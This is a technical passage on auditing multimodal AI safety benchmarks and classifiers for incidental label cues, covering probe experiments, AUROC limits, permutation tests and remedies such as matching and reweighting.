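so the judge also finds the request unsafe without the image. Using the guard model Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge, they measured how often this happened in four datasets.

| Dataset | Request and image judged unsafe | Request alone also judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% |
| JailbreakV, plain requests | 65.36% | 65.00% |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.91% | 30.00% |
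| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% |

Nearly every pair that the judge rated unsafe was also rated unsafe without its image. A judge that made little use of images would produce the same result, so these figures alone don't prove that the requests leak what the images show. But the examples support that explanation. One request mentions an online gambling site and comes with a picture of gambling.

VLSBench is a set of 2,241 pairs intended to avoid this fault. GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests in neutral words, and a further check removed those that still revealed the danger. Some images come from existing datasets and others from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. In one pair, the request is about getting fast results "with this equipment", and the picture shows drugs and syringes.

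Hu and colleagues then compared models before and after safety training that used either text alone or images with text. The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge considered safe. On VLSBench, safe responses include those that warn of the danger.

| Model and safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
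| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images and text | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, images and text | 100.0% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

Text-only training worked about as well as training with images on SafeBench and VLSafe. It was clearly worse on VLSBench for both models, as expected if the requests there no longer reveal the danger.

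But text-only training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score on VLSBench from 13.8% to 67.4%. The model may have learned to apply its safety training to pictures, or it may have become more cautious about everything. VLSBench can't distinguish these possibilities, because all its pairs are meant to be harmful and a model that refused every request would score 100%. The original Qwen2-VL-7B also gave more safe responses when the image was removed, 29.5% compared with 16.0% on 200 of the requests, and many of the extra refusals may simply be reactions to the missing picture. Adding the same neutral requests with harmless pictures would show how much of a high score is general caution.

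### Crossing scenes with requests

Zhang and colleagues' four-way control includes such harmless counterparts. They built it from the 300 pairs of scenes in MSSBench chat, each with two wordings of a request for help with an action that is dangerous only in the hazardous scene. They added requests that only ask for a description of the picture, chosen from a fixed list of eight. Crossing one action request and one observation request with the two scenes gives a group of four records. The fresh and spoiled food from their introductory example would form this group:

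| | Observation: "Describe this dish" | Action: "How do I serve this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe scene: fresh food | Harmless | Harmless |
| Hazardous scene: spoiled food | Harmless | Harmful |

The full set has 600 groups and 2,400 records. Zhang and colleagues kept cases that share an image on the same side of the split.

Their main measure is group-ranking accuracy, the share of groups in which the harmful record gets the highest of the four scores. Random scores would achieve 25%. A rule that uses only the request gives the same score to both records with the action request, one harmful and one harmless. Even if both rank above the records with observation requests, breaking the tie at random picks the harmful one only half the time, so the rule's accuracy is at most 50%. A rule that uses only the scene has the same limit, because it gives the same score to both records with the hazardous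 scene.

The ceiling is higher for an AUROC over all the records. Suppose a rule scores every action request 1 and every observation request 0. The harmful record in a group then ties with one harmless record and outranks the other two, which gives

AUROC = (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 5/6 ≈ 0.833.

The rule can't improve on this by giving different scores to different action requests. Each request appears equally often with a safe and a hazardous scene, so changing its score shifts harmful and harmless records together. An AUROC of 0.83 on this dataset is therefore no evidence that a probe uses both inputs, although it would look good on most benchmarks.

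Zhang and colleagues compared probes given the scene, the request or both. For one comparison, they ran the scene and the request through the model separately, replacing the missing part with a placeholder or a grey canvas, and then joined the two lists of activations. The table shows group-ranking accuracy at the second of the four layers.

| Probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Scene only | 46.8% | 43.3% |
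| Request only | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Scene and request encoded separately, then joined | 93.0% | 85.9% |
| Scene and request encoded together | 95.8% | 93.0% |

Accuracies of 95.8% and 93.0% are far above the 50% limit, so the probes must have used information from both the scene and the request. Most of this information was also available when the model processed the two separately. The published percentages fit a test set of 142 groups. If that is its size, encoding the inputs together yielded only four more correct groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and ten more for SmolVLM2-2.2B.

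At the last layer tested, encoding them together gave worse results than joining separate activations (83.1% against 85.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 55.6% against 80.3% for SmolVLM2-2.2B). A linear probe can therefore use the information most easily in the middle of the model, rather than right before the model starts its answer.

### What two cues can do together

The probe on separately encoded inputs does well because its score is a sum, with one part from the scene and one from the request:

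s = w₁·h(scene) + w₂·h(request) + b.

If a hazardous scene and an action request each add 1 to the probe's score, the four records score 0, 1, 1 and 2. The harmful record always ranks highest, even though the score doesn't depend on how the scene and the request relate.

Crossing cancels a cue that belongs only to the scene or only to the request, because that cue raises the scores of a harmful and a harmless record by the same amount. It doesn't cancel the sum of a scene cue and a request cue, even if neither involves danger. The control reuses MSSBench's photographs, so it keeps their source confound (COCO for the safe scenes, the web for the hazardous ones), which a common canvas would not fully hide. The observation requests all come from the list of eight, which a probe could learn to detect. A probe that detected web photographs and requests outside that list could therefore rank every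 group correctly without detecting any hazard.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly depend on the eight templates, and they did not test the probes on new ones. They also say that the control does not show whether a probe responds to the hazardous object itself. Adding new observation requests to the test data would help show whether the results depend on the wording. The safe and hazardous versions of each scene also need to come from the same source, for instance through SafetyPairs-style editing with both versions passed through the editor.

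A different choice of requests would also make the sum fail. For example, the images could show a full swimming pool and an empty one. Diving in is dangerous only if the pool is empty, while climbing down to the bottom is dangerous for a non-swimmer only if it is full.

| | "How do I dive in here?" | "I can't swim. How do I climb down to the bottom?" |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | Harmless | Harmful |
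| Empty pool | Harmful | Harmless |

A linear probe on separately encoded inputs adds a value for the scene to a value for the request. To rank the diving requests correctly, it would have to give the empty pool a higher value than the full one, but to rank the climbing requests correctly, it would have to do the opposite. It can't do both, so it should fail on groups like this. If a probe succeeded when the model had processed the scene and the request together, the model's activations would have to represent something about the combination. With many such groups, every photograph would appear in both classes, so its source would no longer predict the label either.

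## How to audit a dataset for label cues

An audit searches a dataset for incidental properties that predict the label. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, because a record of where the images came from can reveal a fault that you would otherwise need to train a classifier to find. The table lists the checks in one workable order. In the table, a "reader" is a classifier that receives only part of each item, such as its file properties, its pixel statistics or its request.

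| Step | Statistic | What a positive result means | What a negative result can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record each item's source and processing | Share of harmful items from each source and tool | The source predicts the label | Undocumented edits, or differences within one source |
| Compare size, format, compression, colour, text length and font by class | AUROC of each property alone | The property is a cue in this dataset | A cue that lies in a combination of properties |
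| Train file-only, pixel-statistics and request-only readers out of fold | AUROC and permutation p-value | Part of the item predicts the label, though pixels and requests may do so legitimately | Cues that the reader has no access to or can't learn |
| Group repeated images | Fall in score when all copies share a fold | Repeated images had inflated the score | A cue that new images from the same source also carry |
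| Test on a held-out source | Fall in score on that source | The classifier relied on something specific to the other sources, possibly their hazards | A cue common to all the sources |
| Equalise the suspected property and rescore | Change in score on the same items | The classifier responds to the property, or to the edit itself | Reliance on another sign of the same source |
| Refit the readers on the corrected data | New AUROC and p-value | A cue survived, or the correction created one | A cue too weak to detect in the remaining data |

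Testing on a held-out source and rescoring equalised images both test a particular safety classifier. The other steps examine only the data, so they can't show whether a model uses a cue.

### A cue that survives the first correction

Suppose a dataset has 500 harmful and 500 harmless images, and its builders kept no record of where the images came from. They find that 60% of the harmful images are large, compared with 40% of the harmless ones. JPEG files also make up 60% of the harmful images and 40% of the harmless ones, and the rest are PNG files. Either property alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.60.

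To correct this, the builders remove 100 harmful large JPEGs and 100 harmless small PNGs. Half of the images in each class are now large and half are JPEGs, so neither size nor format alone predicts the label better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The table lists the number of harmful images first, then the number of harmless ones.

| Combination | Original | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
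| Large JPEG | 240 / 40 | 140 / 40 | 40 / 40 |
| Large PNG | 60 / 160 | 60 / 160 | 60 / 60 |
| Small JPEG | 60 / 160 | 60 / 160 | 60 / 60 |
| Small PNG | 140 / 140 | 140 / 40 | 140 / 140 |
| Total | 500 / 500 | 400 / 400 | 300 / 300 |

The rule "large JPEG or small PNG means harmful" was right for 70% of the original images. After the first correction, it was right for 75% (280 harmful and 320 harmless out of 800), so balancing the properties one at a time strengthened the combined cue.

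Logistic regression would miss this cue too because, like a linear probe, it only adds up a value for each property. Its AUROC on the 800 images would be about 0.50. A decision tree, which can split the images by size and then by format, would reach about 0.75. The file-only reader that Barrios and Barrios used was a logistic regression on seven file properties, with no terms for combinations such as "large JPEG". Its near-chance results on benchmarks such as VSCBench therefore don't rule out a cue that depends on a combination.

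Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, demonstrated the problem in a simulation. They generated two groups of 100 items with three properties each. Every property had the same distribution in both groups, but the properties were correlated in only one group. Logistic regression on the separate properties could not distinguish the groups, but it could when they added terms for each pair of properties. A random forest could also distinguish them. They found the same problem in a published study of bombed and unbombed villages in Chechnya. The study had matched the villages so that nearly every characteristic was balanced on its own, but the characteristics together still predicted which villages had been bombed.

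For the second correction, the builders go back to the original 1,000 images and keep equal numbers of harmful and harmless images from each combination of size and format. This leaves 600 images, and size and format no longer predict the label, alone or together. If they had started from the 800 images left after the first correction, only 400 would have remained, because the first correction had removed harmless small PNGs needed for the second.

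### Classifier two-sample tests

A reader can beat chance by luck, especially on a small dataset. A classifier two-sample test checks for this by treating the harmful and harmless items as samples from two distributions and testing whether the distributions are the same. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out five steps:

1. Combine the two samples and label each item by the sample it came from.
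2. Shuffle the items and divide them into training and test parts.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the distributions were identical.

If the distributions are identical and the classes are equal in size, accuracy on n test items is approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 200 test items, the standard deviation is 0.035, so an accuracy of 58% is about 2.3 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.012.

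*Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns that accuracy and p-value measure different things. An accuracy of 60% on 20 images could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.25), while 52% on 100,000 images almost certainly reflects a real but tiny difference. Accuracy can also be high when no single property differs much, because small differences in many dimensions can add up to easy separation, as *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances* (2024) explains. An audit should therefore report the AUROC or accuracy, the p-value and the properties that the reader relied on most.

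Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the test's power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. If a reader's true accuracy is 55% and the significance level is 5%, their formula gives a power of about 97% with 1,200 independent test items, the size of MSSBench chat. With 176 items, the power is only 37%, so a negative result on a small dataset is weak evidence that it has no cue.

### Permutation p-values

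The normal approximation assumes a separate test set. Out-of-fold scoring uses every item for both training and testing, so the scores are not fully independent and a permutation test is safer. The auditor shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis, including the training, and records the new score. After m shuffles, of which b scored at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

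If none of 999 shuffles matches the real score, p is 0.001. In the invented dataset, a decision tree's AUROC of 0.75 on 800 images would almost certainly give this result.

Software often reports b/m instead, which can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show why this is dangerous when there are many tests in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If an auditor checks 100 properties that have nothing to do with the label, using 99 shuffles for each, b/m will be zero for one of them on average. A p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. With the right formula, an auditor who tests 20 properties and divides the 5% significance level among them needs a p-value of at most 0.0025, which takes at least 399 shuffles.

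Retraining after each shuffle also deals with overfitting. A flexible classifier that memorises the real labels will memorise shuffled ones just as easily, so overfitting alone won't make its score on the real labels look unusual. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov can therefore use accuracy on the training data, though they also describe a cross-validated version.

The shuffling must preserve the dataset's structure. In a dataset of matched pairs, the auditor shuffles the two labels only within each pair. If an image appears in several records with the same label, those records should still share a label after the shuffle. Otherwise the test treats copies of one image as independent evidence, and the p-value is too small.

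### Testing a safety classifier

An auditor can check whether a safety classifier relies on the source by training it without one source and then testing it on images from that source. Suppose all 280 of the invented dataset's original large JPEGs, 240 harmful and 40 harmless, came from one news agency. A classifier that had learned only to recognise sources would give these images about the same score, so its AUROC on them would be about 0.5. A classifier that recognised harm would have a higher AUROC. The test needs a source with both labels, because AUROC is undefined when all the items belong to one class.

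Equalising a property and rescoring the same items is a more direct test. Barrios and Barrios letterboxed the MSSBench chat images to a common canvas and rescored them with small open models. AUROC fell only from 0.859 to 0.846 for Qwen3.5-2B and from 0.860 to 0.853 for LFM2.5-VL-3B, so these two models evidently did not depend much on image size. But the AUROC of the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B rose from 0.658 to 0.754, mostly because of cases in which size had agreed with the label. Losing a helpful cue can't explain that rise, so letterboxing must have affected this model in some other way. Applying an edit that leaves the suspected property alone, such as adding equal borders to every image, would help separate the effect of removing the cue from the other effects of editing the image.

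To find out whether removing a cue changes the result of training, researchers have to retrain the classifier on the corrected data. They should compare it with one trained on a random sample of the original data of the same size, since a smaller training set can lower performance by itself.

### What a correction costs

Removing items makes later measurements less precise. MSSBench chat has 600 contrasts, each a pair of one safe and one unsafe case built to be compared with each other. Barrios and Barrios released a corrected split with only 88 of them, chosen because the file cues they had measured fail there. If the variance stays the same, the smaller sample widens confidence intervals by a factor of √(600/88), or about 2.6. On this split, they could not reliably distinguish commercial models whose accuracies differed by 4.5 percentage points or less.

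Filtering a dataset against one classifier also favors images that the classifier gets wrong. In an extreme case, the builders of the invented dataset could take the 800 images left after the first correction and delete the 600 that the combined rule labels correctly. The rule would then be wrong about all 200 remaining images, so the opposite rule would be a perfect shortcut. A milder form occurred in the 88-contrast split, where the file-only reader used in the selection had an AUROC of 0.427 but a refitted one reached 0.597.

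All the readers therefore need refitting after every correction, not just the one for the corrected property, preferably along with a reader of another type that played no part in the filtering. For example, Zhang and colleagues removed image cues by pairing each photograph with both a harmless and a harmful request, but the request alone then became enough to predict the label.

### Matching, reweighting, re-rendering and randomisation

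Builders can break the link between a property and the label in several ways.

| Remedy | Effect on the invented dataset | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Keeps 300 images per class | Discards 400 images |
| Reweighting | Keeps all 1,000, with the precision of about 400 harmful and 320 harmless ones | A few images can dominate the result |
| Re-rendering | Gives all 1,000 the same size and format | Traces of earlier processing can remain |
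| Randomisation | Assigns size and format by chance when the images are made | Covers only what the builders control |

Reweighting gives rare combinations more influence so that the weighted classes have the same mix. Large JPEGs make up 28% of the original dataset, large PNGs 22%, small JPEGs 22% and small PNGs 28%. If the weights bring both classes to this mix, the effective number of images in a class is

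n_eff = 1 / Σ (q² / n),

where q is a combination's target share and n is the number of images the class has in it. For the harmful class this is 1 / (0.28²/240 + 0.22²/60 + 0.22²/60 + 0.28²/140) = 400, and for the harmless class it is 320. The formula assumes that measurements vary equally within each combination.

Reweighting is more precise than matching here, but each of the 40 harmless large JPEGs counts 3.5 times, and so does any labelling error among them. The cue also returns whenever someone uses the dataset without the weights, so matching is safer for a public benchmark. Reweighting suits an analysis that the dataset's builders control.

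Re-rendering takes the least work of the remedies and keeps every image. It works best on images drawn by software, because the builders can redraw them all from the original text with the same font and canvas. Re-rendered photographs can keep traces of their earlier processing.

Builders have to plan randomisation before they create the images. Chance imbalances remain unless they make one random choice for each matched pair, such as one font for each pair of rendered requests. Random assignment is also a useful standard for judging matched data. *New multivariate tests for assessing covariate balance in matched observational studies* (2016) tests whether two matched groups are as similar as a randomised experiment would have made them.

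Matching and reweighting both need some overlap between the classes. If the dataset had no harmless large JPEGs, reweighting could not make up for their absence, and matching would have to drop the harmful ones. Likewise, neither method can remove the source cue when all the harmful images come from one source and all the harmless ones from another.

Sometimes builders can't get images of both classes from the same sources. The law may forbid them to collect or share real images of some kinds of abuse, and photographs of rare accidents may exist only in news archives. The source can also be part of the harm, as with a forged certificate that is dangerous because it resembles a real one. Builders then can't tell from the data how much of a classifier's score comes from the source. They can still use several sources for each class and publish the score of a rule that predicts the label from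 the source alone. They can also test the classifier on a small set in which both classes share a source, even if that set covers only the milder kinds of harm.

### Training on the test set

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, apply out-of-fold readers to benchmarks that are supposed to require vision. Despite the deliberately provocative title, the method is meant to help designers check a benchmark before release, not to train models for use. The researchers fine-tune the language model Qwen2-7B on a benchmark's questions and answers, without the images. They then use out-of-fold scoring to give each question a bias score, which is high if the model can answer from the text alone.

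Comparing the results with those of the same model before fine-tuning is important because a language model can answer some questions from general knowledge. The scores in the table are percentages that average the probability the model gives to the correct option and, for numerical questions, a measure of how close the answer is.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain in points |
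|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (basic visual skills) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (knowledge-intensive questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates, which leaves regular patterns in the answers. For instance, when CV-Bench asks which object is closer, the answer is books in 60 of 64 questions. A test without images or fine-tuning would have missed much of this. Before fine-tuning, the model scored almost the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), but fine-tuning raised its VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and its MMStar score by only 5.4.

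A benchmark may not need its images even if fine-tuning produces only a small gain. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably from knowledge it already had. The size of the gain also depends on scoring. On CV-Bench, it would be 18.4 points instead of 13.1 if wrongly formatted answers given before fine-tuning counted as errors.

Brown and colleagues also used a random forest with hand-made features, such as an object's average size in the training parts. A feature like this can leak the answer if it is calculated using the question under test. To check for this, they shuffle the answers in the held-out part and confirm that none of the feature values there change. Grouping questions by scene when splitting the data lowered the forest's score on VSI-Bench from 43.0% to 38.8%, but the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points,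 so repeated scenes were not the main reason for the model's gain.

Their automated remedy, iterative bias pruning, repeatedly removes a batch of the questions with the highest bias scores. It recalculates the remaining scores after each batch because removing questions changes the answer patterns among the rest. It stops when it has removed a set number of questions or when no remaining score is above a chosen limit.

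To test pruning, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions built with VSI-Bench's templates and measured the gap between its scores with and without vision. The gap was 12.4 points on the full benchmark. They then removed 54% of the benchmark's questions in different ways.

| Removal method | Gap between scores with and without vision |
|---|---|
| Random | 12.2 to 12.4 points |
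| Iterative pruning within each question type | 14.1 to 14.7 points |
| Filters written by hand for each question type | 16.7 points |

Random removal left the gap almost unchanged, so the gap widened because of which questions Brown and colleagues removed, not how many. But the hand-written filters also changed the benchmark's content, removing 85.7% of one kind of question about direction and 2.3% of an easier kind. The researchers did not repeat the full audit on the pruned set, where the model still scored 32.0% without vision, down from 44.7%.

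As a control, they pruned 100 questions from MMMU, where the first audit had found little to remove. The gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points for the model they tested, well within the range that random removals produced.

These experiments concern cues in text. For image cues in a safety dataset, the same design works best when the input is limited to file properties and coarse pixel statistics, because a person or model given the whole image could predict the label by recognising the danger rather than by using a cue.

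### The Benchmark Card

Barrios and Barrios propose the Benchmark Card, a standard seven-field form for reporting results like these. The table shows entries for MSSBench chat and for HoliSafe, a benchmark in which most images appear with both a safe and an unsafe request. The model results come from their fourteen open models.

| Field | What it records | MSSBench chat | HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
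| File-only recovery | AUROC of the file-only reader | 0.879 | 0.578 |
| Request-only recovery | Best model's AUROC without the image | 0.500 | 0.914 |
| File leakage | Whether size, source or a division of the items gives away the label | Yes, size | No |
| Situation share | Share of the variation in scores, apart from the label's effect, that comes from the situation | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Ranking against labelling | Models that rank pairs better than they label cases | 12 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
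| Prevalence sensitivity | Share of threshold error that a label-free threshold removes when 50% or 10% of cases are unsafe | 65.9% or 30.8% | 70.4% or 26.9% |
| Controlled subset | Released cases on which the measured cues fail | 88 contrasts | 573 same-image pairs |

The first three fields and the last describe cues in the data, and the other three help interpret a model's score. For prevalence sensitivity, the label-free threshold is the average score of a batch, which works less well when few cases in the batch are unsafe.

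A single score for a whole benchmark can hide a cue in part of it. HoliSafe's file-only AUROC was only 0.578 overall, but it was 0.866 on the 263 cases whose images have only one label and 0.503 on the images that have both labels, where the file can't reveal the answer. The card has no separate field for pixel statistics, so a colour cue like the one in MMSafeAware might not appear on it. Auditors could add that field, along with a p-value for each reader and results for each source. Barrios and Barrios also recommend that builders publish the source and resolution of every image, which would let others repeat the first steps of the audit.
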